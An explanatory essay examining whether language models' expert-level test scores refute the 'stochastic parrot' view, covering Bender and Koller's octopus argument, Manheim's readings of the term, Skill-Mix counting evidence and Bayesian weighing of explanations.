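# Does expert-level performance refute the stochastic parrot view of language models?

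## What it means to call a language model a stochastic parrot

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. In 2021 four researchers gave such models the unflattering name "stochastic parrots". Stochastic means subject to chance, and a parrot is usually thought to repeat human speech without understanding it. The stochastic parrot view is that a language model uses probability to recombine linguistic forms from its training text, without reference to meaning. Linguistic forms are the words and symbols themselves, as distinct from what they are about.

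*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mostly about matters other than the phrase in its title, such as the energy that large models consume and the biases in text from the web. Google asked Timnit Gebru, who worked there, to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it, and her departure in December 2020 brought the paper wide attention months before it was published. The phrase then spread beyond the paper. In December 2022 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". People now apply the phrase to systems quite different from those of 2021, and they mean several things by it.

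### How a language model produces an answer

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are common words, parts of rarer words and punctuation marks. For any sequence of tokens the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", almost all of the probability falls on "Paris"; after "My favourite colour is", it spreads over half a dozen words. The product of these step-by-step probabilities is the probability of a whole text:

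P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar reads "given".

The model acquires these probabilities in pretraining, the first stage of its training. Developers feed it a very large collection of text, and at each position the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that follows. The program then assigns a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, which is about 0.7 if the probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. It adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the penalty slightly smaller. Nobody enters grammar or chemistry by hand. The parameters can come to encode any regularity that lowers the penalty, and regularities of very different kinds do. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) point out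 in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* that everything that makes a person likely to continue an utterance in one way (knowledge of the world, mood, grammar, belief) is reduced to a single score.

The system generates text by drawing a token according to the probabilities, adding it to the sequence and repeating the step. This random draw, called sampling, is the most visible source of the "stochastic" in the name. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the system always takes the top one, so generation no longer involves a random draw. This setting matters little to the dispute over understanding.

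A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may well produce five more, as on an exam sheet. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, remarks that such base models are lousy conversationalists despite what they have learned, and that the public ignored GPT-3 but was astonished by ChatGPT, a fine-tuned version of it. To fine-tune a model, developers train it further on examples of good answers, and they collect human ratings and shift the model towards the answers that people prefer.

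Since about 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning on checked answers. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose solution a program can verify, such as a sum, a piece of software with tests, or a formal proof, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct rather than on how closely the text resembles human writing. Models trained heavily this way usually write out their working at length before they answer, and developers sell them as "reasoning models".

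Finally, most products put tools around the model. Software runs code that the model has written, searches the web or looks up a record, and pastes the result back into the text. A test score for such a product measures the model and its tools together. Salvaggio (2026), an artist and writer who went through the 2021 passage line by line, does not think that tools change much at the level of meaning. His example is a model with access to a live railway timetable. The model can now confirm that a train has left, which is useful, but it receives the state of the train as more text.

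### The 2021 passage, clause by clause

Bender and colleagues define a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", in a part of their paper about why readers find machine text meaningful. "Haphazardly" is the weakest word in the definition, because text that keeps to its topic for several paragraphs is not haphazard in the ordinary sense. Bender and colleagues grant on the same page that newer models produce such text, which they call "seemingly" coherent. The word makes most sense if it means that the model orders the forms without intending to tell anybody anything.

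The passage doesn't specify the length of the forms that the model "has observed in its vast training data". If single words count, the clause is true but harmless, because nearly every writer of English also stitches together forms they have seen before. If the forms are sentences or paragraphs, the clause means that the model copies. A good part of the later disagreement comes from people assuming different lengths.

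The model is said to stitch linguistic forms together "according to probabilistic information about how they combine". This describes pretraining accurately but leaves open what kind of information the probabilities carry. Information about how forms combine includes the fact that "butter" often follows "bread and", but also the fact that the last page of a detective story names the person the clues pointed to. A model can use the second fact only by somehow keeping track of the clues. Zimmerman and colleagues therefore distinguish a strong version of the view, on which token co-occurrence, surface syntax and similar symbol patterns explain everything a model does. They note that if patterns at any level of abstraction count, all of a model's behaviour can be described as pattern matching, and the phrase no longer excludes anything.

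The most important phrase in the definition is "without any reference to meaning". A few lines earlier, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" says that machine text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind, and that it cannot be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This reason supports the denial of communicative intent fairly well, but it gives much less support to the denial of a model of the world. Text about the world carries information about the world whether or not anyone was listening, and researchers can investigate whether a network builds a usable picture from it. Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the paper, finds the claim about the reader's state of mind the hardest to accept, since an entire industry now tunes these systems to an imagined reader.

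Bender and colleagues were writing about systems that were small and simple by present standards. Their list runs from BERT (2019; 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of text), which fills in missing words, to GPT-3 (2020; 175 billion and 570 gigabytes) and Switch-C (2021; 1.6 trillion and 745 gigabytes). They define a language model as any system trained to predict strings of text. Today's models start with that training and then go through later stages, so it is fair to ask whether the definition still applies.

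Researchers disagree about whether the term still applies. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) concludes that reasoning models are no longer mere stochastic parrots, but it treats what a system fundamentally is as a separate question from how well it performs. Bender still maintains, in a 2025 book with Alex Hanna, that the models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". Lupyan quotes this claim and rejects it. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the original stochastic parrots paper with Bender, said in 2026 that the name does not fit AI systems, which she distinguished from language models.

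### Two senses of "understanding"

The phrase "without any reference to meaning" leans on an earlier argument. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the initials stand for natural language understanding), define meaning as a relation between language and something outside language. Formally it is a set of pairs,

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions, I the set of communicative intents, and a pair (e, i) belongs to M if a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. To understand is to get from e to i. The dictionary sense of the words is only a halfway house on this route. Someone who warns a host never to invite two "China trips" to one party means two people just back from China, and the listener has to work that out from the situation.

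From this definition, they argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn M, because its training data lacks one side of every pair. Their clearest example is a model asked to execute a program after reading all the Java programs on GitHub, a large public store of code, but never seeing a program's inputs and outputs. They say this test is unfair because the training data lacks the information needed to pass it, which is what they mean to show. They also tell a story about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable.

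In their account, the things outside language need not be physical. Their examples include bank accounts, computer file systems and purely hypothetical worlds, so lacking a body does not by itself prevent a system from understanding mathematics. They also grant that code repositories contain unit tests, small checks that pair an input with the expected output, and that a learner able to interpret these would have "partial grounding". Reinforcement learning on checked answers provides many such signals. The 2020 impossibility argument is about training on form alone, and applying it to reinforcement learning of this kind would take further steps.

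Understanding in this sense, as mapping, is one meaning of the word. Another is functional understanding, the ability to use knowledge correctly and flexibly in new cases, whatever the system is made of. A teacher who sets an unfamiliar problem to find out whether a pupil "really understands" fractions is testing for functional understanding.

Machine translation shows how much the two senses of understanding can differ. Bender and Koller discuss systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired sentences. If these systems ever became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, they write, this would seem to contradict their thesis, unless one concludes that accurate translation does not require understanding the sentences. In the functional sense of understanding, that conclusion is ruled out, or at least much harder to defend, because translating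 new sentences accurately is a large part of understanding them.

Some writers would drop the mapping requirement. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) treats "grounded meaning" as a requirement of certain linguistic theories, not of language itself, and follows the linguist Mańczak in defining a language as the totality of its texts. This view may work for linguistics, but it fits medicine less well, because a diagnosis is about a patient and is wrong if the patient has something else, however consistent it is with other texts.

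A high score on new questions is direct evidence of functional understanding, at least within the range of the test. It is evidence of understanding as mapping only if we add a premise about what a system could not do without the mapping.

### Seven claims under one label

The disagreement over "meaning" is one of several that the phrase covers. In *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, David Manheim separates seven claims that people make when they call a model a parrot. He judges how well each claim held up in 2021 and how well it holds up now, and he expects disagreement with his judgments.

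| Reading | What it claims | Manheim's verdict: at first | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | The model is a table of transition statistics between tokens | Never alive | Dead |
| Optimization-artifact | Its competence is brittle pattern-matching that breaks on unfamiliar material | Wounded | Ill or dead |
| Unreasoning | It lacks the kind of internal process that reasoning requires | Alive | Ill or dead |
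| Frozen | It cannot revise its beliefs | Alive | Dead |
| Teleological | It has no goals of its own | Alive | Ill |
| Social-normative | It is not answerable for what it asserts | Alive | Caged and unkillable |
| Spiritual | It lacks some non-computational ingredient, such as a soul or consciousness | Immortal but incorporeal | Unkillable |

Test scores are strong evidence against the Markovian reading. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of twenty tokens, so a table of observed frequencies would have no entry for almost every new question of that length and could not produce a run of correct answers to such questions. Any model with a fixed window of text is mathematically a Markov chain over the contents of the window, but this doesn't tell us what the model does with those contents. It is doubtful, though, that anyone held the Markovian view of the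 models in question. A commenter under Manheim's post observes that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) describes the move from older word-counting models to the present kind as a series of big steps.

The optimization-artifact reading is the most vulnerable to a well-made test, because it predicts that a model's competence will collapse when the material changes. Examiners can check this by changing the material. An ordinary exam score is weak evidence here unless the questions are new to the model.

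If calling a model a stochastic parrot means that it does not reason, a test score is at best indirect evidence for or against the claim. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, holds that reasoning requires explicit manipulation of symbols. A right answer does not show whether the model manipulated symbols in this way, though Manheim thinks that robust success on new problems makes it hard to deny across the board that models reason. Someone who holds that reasoning is nothing more than the right pattern of responses, with due sensitivity to context, will treat the score as decisive.

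An exam taken from memory has no bearing on the frozen reading, but a test has some if it supplies new facts in the question and then checks whether later answers respect them. Models have managed simple versions of such a test since GPT-3. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" mentions few-shot learning, where a model picks up a task from a handful of examples, though it describes this as retraining on very small datasets. This counts against Manheim's claim that the evidence could not have been seen in 2021. The remaining dispute over this reading is whether a change that lasts only as long as the conversation counts as a change of belief.

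Scores on short questions don't show whether a model has goals. Success in long tasks, where the system has to pursue an aim despite setbacks, is evidence of goal-directed behaviour, but a defender of the teleological reading can reply that the goals belong to the user. The social-normative reading is even harder to refute with performance. If a model that had answered every question on a medical licensing exam correctly harmed a patient, the only people who could be struck off the register would be those who deployed it. The spiritual reading, by definition, does not admit performance as evidence.

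As the same commenter under Manheim's post points out, the list omits grounding, the connection of words to things outside the text. Grounding is central to Bender and Koller's argument, so it belongs on the list as an eighth reading, and probably the most important one. Scores bear on it only through the further premise already mentioned. Manheim is surely right that the ambiguity lets critics whose version has failed move to another without saying so. He borrows Andrew Critch's term "conflationary alliance" for people who share a slogan but mean different things by it. Defenders of the models can exploit the same ambiguity by refuting the claim that a model is a table of transition statistics and then claiming to have refuted the stochastic parrot view altogether.

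### Three explanations of a right answer

Suppose a test contains this question: "Anna faces north and makes two quarter-turns to the right. Which way does she face?" A model answers "south". What produced the answer?

The model may have answered by near-copying, which means reproducing a training item or a close variant of it. In that case, the puzzle and its solution would have appeared together on some web page, perhaps with Tom in place of Anna.

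Strong imitation, which needs no such page, means writing new text as the best human experts would, using general patterns in text without representing what the text is about. The training data contain many thousands of passages in which people march, steer ships and solve school puzzles. In these passages, two right turns go with words for the opposite direction, and "south" is the opposite of "north". A model that has absorbed these patterns can write a new, well-phrased solution even though nothing inside it represents which way Anna is facing.

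A system with model-based competence gives answers that causally depend on its internal representations of the subject matter. For example, some pattern of activity in the network encodes a heading, each "quarter-turn to the right" in the text shifts it by ninety degrees, and the final heading determines the word that comes out. If a researcher changed the encoded heading from south to west, the answer would change to "west".

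All three give "south", so that answer alone cannot distinguish them. If the question is changed to seven quarter-turns, the correct answer is west, but a copier that matches the puzzle to the similar one it has stored still gives "south". A strong imitator may or may not get it right, depending on how general its patterns are. A pattern that gave the right answer for every starting direction and every number of turns would have to track the turns in cycles of four, and it is hard to see how that differs from representing the heading. Zimmerman and colleagues likewise see no sharp line between surface patterns and abstract ones. Strong imitation is therefore a distinct explanation as long as something less than the full structure of the subject would have been enough to produce the answer. One model may also copy on one question and compute on the next, so the explanations have to be compared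 case by case.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, is one concept that helps in judging the cases. It ranges from the exact item with its answer to a forum thread about a similar problem. It makes near-copying possible but doesn't prove that it happened. Copying was already a concrete worry in 2021, when Bender and colleagues cited work in which researchers extracted personal details from a model's training text, and extracted more from larger models than from smaller ones.

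Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can lack it even when it is free of contamination. Examiners ask trainee doctors a few hundred questions and infer a great deal about abilities they did not test, because people who can answer the questions usually have those other abilities too. That inference rests on experience with people, so it needs separate support when the candidate is a program.

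Bender and Koller give two cases in which BERT failed. It had done remarkably well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance when Niven and Kao (2019) added items that negated one part of the originals, so that particular words no longer hinted at the right answer. McCoy and colleagues (2019) found that BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another largely by the words and phrases they shared. It did significantly worse than chance on sentences chosen to make that shortcut misleading.

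BERT is a very old model, and its failures do not transfer to its successors, but the test method does and can also yield the opposite result. Zimmerman and colleagues gave five model set-ups written descriptions of invented languages with no samples, so familiar word statistics often favored the wrong output. In all three families of tasks, the outputs shifted in the direction the instructions required, though some models did far better than others. Zimmerman and colleagues take this as refuting the strong version of the parrot view, but not as evidence of understanding equivalent to a human's.

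## The case that expert performance counts against mere imitation

Many people reject the stochastic parrot view because of what the models can do. They seldom set the argument out in steps, but it comes to this:

1. People who succeed at these tasks (diagnosing a patient from case notes, answering a doctoral-level question, proving a theorem) have to reason about the subject.
2. The answers, and close variants of them, are not in the model's training data.
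3. If a system keeps succeeding at such tasks without having the answers to hand, the best explanation is that it represents the subject and works the answers out from that representation.
4. So the model probably has model-based competence and is not merely recombining linguistic forms.

This argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its conclusion can only be probable. If the answers are missing from the training data, near-copying can't explain the performance. Strong imitation still could, and the only thing against it is the claim that reasoning is a better explanation. The fact that people need to reason about these tasks supports that claim, but less than it seems to, because some tasks require people to reason only because their memories are small. For example, a person has to calculate which weekday 14 March 1893 fell on, even though the answer is printed in an almanac.

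### Prediction and understanding

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that a system cannot predict text well without understanding it. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) makes this idea more precise with a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammar allows "they" to mean either group, but a reader picks the councilmen because demonstrations can turn violent and councilmen dislike violence. A model that gives the two readings equal probability incurs a penalty of about 0.7 for an uncertainty that no human reader has. Language models from around 2016 were uncertain in this way.

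Arora and Goyal divide a model's average penalty into two parts. One is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove, because people may continue a sentence in many ways. The rest is excess, and misunderstandings like the one about the councilmen belong to it. Researchers fitted this formula to DeepMind's Chinchilla models:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the average penalty, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 1.69 is the part of the penalty that can't be removed. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.94, which is 0.25 above that minimum. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, it gives 1.81, an excess of 0.12. The total falls by only about 6 per cent, but the excess halves. A small improvement in prediction can therefore accompany a large drop in misunderstandings.

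This makes Hinton's claim plausible for functional understanding. It doesn't address understanding as mapping, since Bender and Koller could accept every number above and still say that the model relates text only to text. A model can also greatly reduce its excess with shortcuts, as BERT did on tests that its critics later found to be flawed, so Hinton's claim is more convincing about the last errors to disappear than about the first.

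Sébastien Bubeck, who led the work on "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023), argued that language models understand in a public debate with Bender in March 2025. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), he described how models had gone from high-school mathematics to problems that no human can solve alone. But in his view, benchmarks do not show understanding, and only someone who talks to a system and probes how deep it can go can judge whether it understands. He ended by calling the models both parrot and spark, with the balance shifting.

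Bubeck's position is more careful than the numbered argument, and he has a point about probing. A follow-up question can expose a copied answer, because the copier has nothing further to draw on. But the verdict then depends on the questioner. Bender argued in the same debate that a chatbot makes sense only because the people talking to it are making sense of it. When the conversation is private, outsiders have little way to tell who is right.

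### Counting combinations of skills

Outsiders can rarely check whether an answer was in the training data, because developers seldom publish what they trained on. Arora and Goyal get round this by counting. Suppose there are 1,000 basic skills, such as using a metaphor or drawing an inference from "because". The number of ways to choose k of them is

1000! / (k! × (1000 − k)!)

which is about 41 billion for four skills, 8.3 trillion for five and 1.4 quadrillion for six. If a model can handle combinations picked at random from so large a set, it must be handling many that it never met.

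Arora and Goyal also explain why a model might manage this. They assume that each piece of text requires a random handful of skills, and they measure competence by multiple-choice questions about the text. If a model makes mistakes on 10 per cent of texts and the texts are joined in pairs, it makes mistakes on at most 20 per cent of the pairs. If its error rate halves, the figure for pairs falls back to at most 10 per cent. Each pair requires twice as many skills as a single text, so the competence that a 10 per cent error rate guaranteed for single skills now extends to pairs of skills. Tenfold growth in parameters and data roughly halves the excess loss, so it should double the number of skills that the model can combine.

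In Arora and Goyal's example, a model becomes good at single skills after training on 10¹⁰ tokens, roughly the amount for GPT-2. After three tenfold increases, to 10¹³ tokens, it should handle most combinations of eight skills well. With 10,000 skills, they count 10³² such combinations. That figure counts each ordering of the same eight skills separately, but ignoring order still leaves about 2.5 × 10²⁷, far more than 10¹³ tokens of text can contain.

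The derivation assumes that skills mix at random, although a court judgment and a love letter each require skills that tend to go together. It also assumes that mistakes on the multiple-choice questions track the excess, and that the formula for the penalty keeps holding as models grow. Even if all this holds, the guarantee covers only the kind of text the model was trained on, and Arora and Goyal accept that a model may fail to learn many of the combinations.

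Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, tested the idea in *Skill-Mix* (2023). They listed 101 language skills and 100 fairly rare topics. For each question, they picked k skills and one topic at random and asked a model for a text on that topic that used all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences. For one question, GPT-4 had to write about duelling using a metaphor, a statistical syllogism, everyday physics and a self-serving bias. It wrote as a boastful duellist whose victory in "this dance with steel" is as certain as an object falling, and who could lose only because of uneven ground. Its answer was one sentence too long, but it fixed this when asked to check. When the researchers tried some of the four-skill questions themselves, they needed more than seven minutes for each.

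A text earned full marks if it showed every skill, kept to the topic and the length, and made sense. Models had three tries at each combination, and only the best counted. GPT-4 got full marks on 94 per cent of the two-skill combinations, 36 per cent with five skills and 29 per cent with six. GPT-3.5 Turbo, its predecessor, fell from 53 per cent with two skills to 4 per cent with five. Yu and colleagues then made the test harder by leaving out the 17 most common skills and giving no point for a skill the text named. GPT-4's scores dropped to 12 per cent with five skills and 8 per cent with six.

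Were those successes new? Here counting alone is not enough. With 84 skills left and 100 topics, there are about 3 billion five-skill combinations, fewer than the 50 billion sentences that Yu and colleagues allow for the training text. So they also use the rarity of the skills. In RedPajama, a public collection of text that stands in for GPT-4's undisclosed data, an average skill has a frequency of at most 0.0144 and an average topic of at most 0.0022. If skills occur independently, the expected number of times that a given five-skill combination turns up is at most

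0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 0.07.

The corpus can thus contain at most 7 per cent of the combinations. Even if GPT-4 succeeded on all of these, about two-fifths of its successes must have been on combinations that were not in the corpus. With six skills, the corpus can contain at most 0.1 per cent of the combinations, so nearly all the successes must have been on new ones.

The five-skill result depends heavily on the assumed size of the training set. Arora (2023), in *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, a short talk on the same work, assumes a training set of about 10 trillion, presumably tokens. At 20 tokens to a sentence, that is ten times the number of sentences in the calculation above, and it raises the ceiling from 7 to 70 per cent, far above GPT-4's score. The six-skill ceiling rises only to 1 per cent, so that result still holds, but it is based on very few texts. If the harsher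 scores come from the same hundred combinations as the original ones, as they appear to, only about a third of those combinations would consist of six uncommon skills, and a success rate of 8 per cent would mean two or three successes. Yu and colleagues also tested only pairs of skills for independence. GPT-4 graded the texts, with spot checks by the researchers, and it slightly favoured models of its own family.

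Hinton nevertheless found the work convincing, and in Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* he called it the most rigorous method he had seen for showing that GPT-4 is "much more than a mere stochastic parrot". Whether it shows this depends on how "stochastic parrot" is defined. Yu and colleagues define going beyond one as correctly using combinations of skills and topic that were absent from the training text. Meeting that standard rules out near-copying as an explanation of the new combinations. But strong imitation also produces new passages, and the 2021 definition describes a system that recombines text. A crude version of the parrot view still has trouble explaining how five or six pieces could make sense together in at most four or five sentences, on a topic somebody else had picked. Arora himself told Quanta Magazine that the work has no bearing on whether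 what a model writes is accurate, which matters a good deal when applying it to diagnoses.

Skill-Mix is also an old result, and in 2023 Yu and colleagues found comparable evidence only for GPT-4. Arora has since become more confident. Reporting on a talk in Heidelberg, Skuse writes in *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away* that Arora thinks the parrot view should have died when GPT-4 arrived. His reasons are that newer models go through several stages of training, learn partly from text that other models wrote, and can improve themselves. These changes also make the counting argument harder to apply, because nobody outside the company can establish an upper limit on what the training text contains.

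### How far a result should move anyone

Probability theory gives a way of weighing a result without first settling what a parrot is. Let A and B be two explanations and E the result. Then

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B).

The left side is the posterior odds, which compare the explanations after the result is known. They equal the prior odds, which compare the explanations beforehand, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the result if A is true divided by its probability if B is true. If the result is equally probable under both explanations, the ratio is 1 and the result doesn't favor either one, however impressive it looks.

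Suppose a model correctly answers an exam question that had leaked, with its answer, onto a public forum before training. Suppose also that a copier, a strong imitator and a system with model-based competence would each get it right 95 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio between any two of these explanations is then 1, so someone who thought all three equally likely before the exam should still think so afterwards.

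In the other case, a model writes a proof of an open problem, and a program verifies every step. A copier could produce it only if somebody had already posted an unnoticed proof. Suppose the chances of success are as follows, with equal probabilities at the start:

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a proof if it is true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copying | 33% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
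| Strong imitation | 33% | 2% | 17% |
| Model-based competence | 33% | 10% | 83% |

The proof almost rules out near-copying. Strong imitation loses only half of its probability, because the ratio against it is 5 rather than 1,000. Someone who initially thought strong imitation twenty times as likely as model-based competence would still think it four times as likely. The whole dispute is about the 2 per cent chance that strong imitation would produce the proof. Hinton would presumably make that figure far smaller, while a sceptic might raise it to 10 per cent, in which case the proof would not distinguish the two explanations. Skill-Mix estimates what near-copying could achieve with six skills, but not what strong imitation could.

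Failures count as well. Suppose the model had made a hundred independent attempts at equally hard problems and this was its only success. On the numbers in the table, model-based competence predicts about ten proofs and strong imitation about two. Exactly one proof in a hundred attempts is then some 900 times more probable under strong imitation, so the evidence favors imitation. A reader who hears only about the proof can't know this. A reader also can't simply multiply the ratios of many successes together, because the same shortcut may solve fifty exam questions of the same type.

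### Do sceptics apply a double standard?

In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London who studies insects, argues that many sceptics don't weigh the evidence in this way. He thinks he has seen the pattern before. Someone is committed in advance to the view that a certain kind of creature cannot have some ability. When the creature does what would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, that person redescribes the performance as mere imitation, instinct or surface patterning.

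Gilestro gives the example of bumblebees in an experiment by Loukola and colleagues (2017). The bees watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. On their own turn, they rolled the nearest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen moved. Gilestro complains that people still respond to findings like this by saying that insects are reflexive. His human example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet in Boston. Eighteen prominent citizens examined her in 1772 because printers did not believe that an African woman could have written her poems. He stresses that he is comparing only the form of the error, and is not likening the wrong done to her to anything that happens to a machine.

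Gilestro sees the same double standard in how people judge models. When a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry", critics conclude that it has no understanding, although the error arises partly because the model receives tokens rather than letters. Nobody concludes much when a person can't instantly multiply 347 by 892, or asks a mathematician to prove that she never saw a similar problem as a student. Gilestro accepts checking a particular test for contamination, and objects only to dismissing every result as contaminated without checking. He also describes a study by Loru and colleagues (2025) in which models agreed with expert ratings of news sources 85 to 97 per cent of the time, while lay people did no better than chance. The researchers described the models' success as an illusion of knowledge, and the people's failure as the use of different and less consistent indicators.

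The study of news sources is a weaker example than he supposes. The web is full of remarks about which outlets are reliable, so a system could agree with the experts by repeating what it had read about the outlets' reputations. The lay people had no such collection of remarks to draw on, so it is reasonable to interpret the two scores differently. The bee experiment is persuasive because it included a choice where copying predicts that the bee will pick one ball and a grasp of the task allows it to pick another. That should make enthusiasts about exam scores uneasy, and anyone who wants equal standards for bees and models should ask for similar tests of models.

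Sceptics can also answer the charge directly by arguing that a human's score is informative because we already know a good deal about how humans reach answers. Bender made a similar argument in her debate with Bubeck. According to the Computer History Museum, she said that we don't benchmark people but give them licensing and academic exams to measure understanding. She argued that a system's responses to text may look like reasoning but test only how closely the system models its training data.

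Likelihood ratios make the reply more exact. Suppose 80 per cent of competent candidates score above 90 on an exam. Perhaps 1 per cent of people without the competence would do so, because nobody can memorise a whole library, but 40 per cent of programs without it might, if they had trained on that library. A score above 90 then has a likelihood ratio of 80 for a person and 2 for a program. The examiner applies the same rule to both, and would also give less weight to the score of a person known to have had the questions in advance.

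Gilestro concedes that how a system was built is evidence about it, but asks how much that evidence should count once other evidence builds up. He imagines that the same model had arrived on an alien probe, with no record of how it was built, and suspects that many readers would then think it more likely to be intelligent. He also points out that nobody can yet fully explain how neurons give rise to understanding. Our knowledge of how humans reach answers comes mostly from seeing which abilities go together in people and from what people report about their own thinking.

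The sceptic's reply therefore works against a raw exam score, but it gets weaker as the test improves. The 40 per cent came from the library, so it must fall when examiners write new questions whose answers no source contains, unless the sceptic can describe another way a program without the competence would reach those answers.

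## The case that no test score can refute the view

Writing new exam questions can answer sceptics who doubt the exam, but it doesn't address Emily Bender's objection. In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, a May 2026 Medium post, she says that the phrase "stochastic parrot" is a description, not an argument or an empirical hypothesis. If she is right, people who offer a test result as a refutation have misunderstood what they are trying to refute. To those who point out that models write things nobody has written before, she replies that the word "stochastic" would lead us to expect new output.

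Margaret Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, had already said in March that the phrase concerns language models, not everything sold as AI, and that it doesn't imply incompetence. She and her co-authors meant it to expose the bad inference that models are intelligent because they produce fluent language, which people associate with intelligence. In a passage that a commenter quotes under *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, she adds that developers don't design these models to play text back verbatim. She says a model learns which sequences each piece of text tends to occur in, then parrots smaller spans that make a probable continuation. She applies "stochastic" to training as well, because chance affects how the program adjusts the parameters.

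Bender (2026) objects that the term "AI" lumps together separate systems, each built for its own purpose, such as protein folding, chess or translation, and so creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. That objection is fair for a protein-folding program. But a single chatbot now translates, writes software and answers chemistry questions, so the label isn't what makes it seem flexible.

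These clarifications make the view compatible with any exam score, but they also mean it can't be used, as it often is, to cast doubt on a model's competence. A hospital manager who distrusts a model's diagnoses because it is "only a stochastic parrot" gets no support from Margaret Mitchell, since a parrot in her sense may be competent. Bender's position is less clear. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) argue that even flawless execution of a task doesn't make a system intelligent. But they also write that describing systems as human-like oversells something "likely to under-deliver", and test scores are certainly relevant to that prediction.

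### What the description excludes

Bender's position has a sound core. A player piano can play a Chopin study without a wrong note, so you can't tell whether anyone is at the keyboard just by listening. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender says that readers imagine a mind behind a text because people draw on context and knowledge when they write. She says that no such mind exists behind a machine's text, and that the machine remixes text. Salvaggio prefers a narrower version, in which a stochastic parrot is a system that produces fluent text without informed intention or accountability. That version would not apply to a system that spoke because it had something to tell people and that answered for what it said, but no exam tests for either.

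The critics' best answer is that the 2021 definition contains two claims. The first is that a model works with probabilities learned from text, which anyone can confirm from engineering documents. The second, that it does so "without any reference to meaning", doesn't follow from the first. The neurons of a person who understands Chopin fire when their inputs pass a threshold, and that fact doesn't show that the person lacks understanding. If the second claim is about what goes on in the network, researchers can look for evidence against it. If it is true by definition, it only describes how Bender uses the word "meaning" and gives someone who uses the word differently no new information about the machine.

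Bender and Inie cite a warning that suggests how the view could be refuted. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked researchers who name the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believe the name. He said they should call it "G0034" and see whether they can convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. This is good advice, but it assumes that somebody might succeed. Peter Mawhorter, a computer scientist at Wellesley College, suggests what could count as success. He counts a conversation with a mechanical parrot as real if the parrot and the person have "convergent mental structures that share referents". On this account, saying that a parrot doesn't understand means that its inner states don't correspond to the things its words are about, and that claim could turn out to be false.

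Bender's remark about novelty doesn't explain correct answers. If three tokens are plausible at every step, random draws can produce 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different texts of twenty tokens, so a new text is unsurprising. But if the question is hard, very few of those texts may be correct, and chance doesn't explain why the model writes one of them. Nor does novelty require chance, since a model at temperature zero makes no random draws and still writes new text in answer to a new question. The stochastic parrot description implies nothing about whether output will be correct, so new and correct output doesn't refute it, and a model's failures don't support it.

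### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller's paper of 2020 is less cautious. They illustrate their argument about training on form alone with a story that contains predictions.

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages over a telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus called O taps the cable. O can't see the islands and at first knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it can predict how B will answer A. It also notices that certain words turn up in similar contexts. But O has never seen a coconut, and if shown one beside a rope, it couldn't tell which was the coconut.

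One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because O can produce something close to what B used to say. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends B instructions for building it and asks how well it works. O doesn't know what the words refer to, so it can't try the design. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did when A wrote about ropes and nails. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say that she alone gives the reply its meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O has no idea what she means, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

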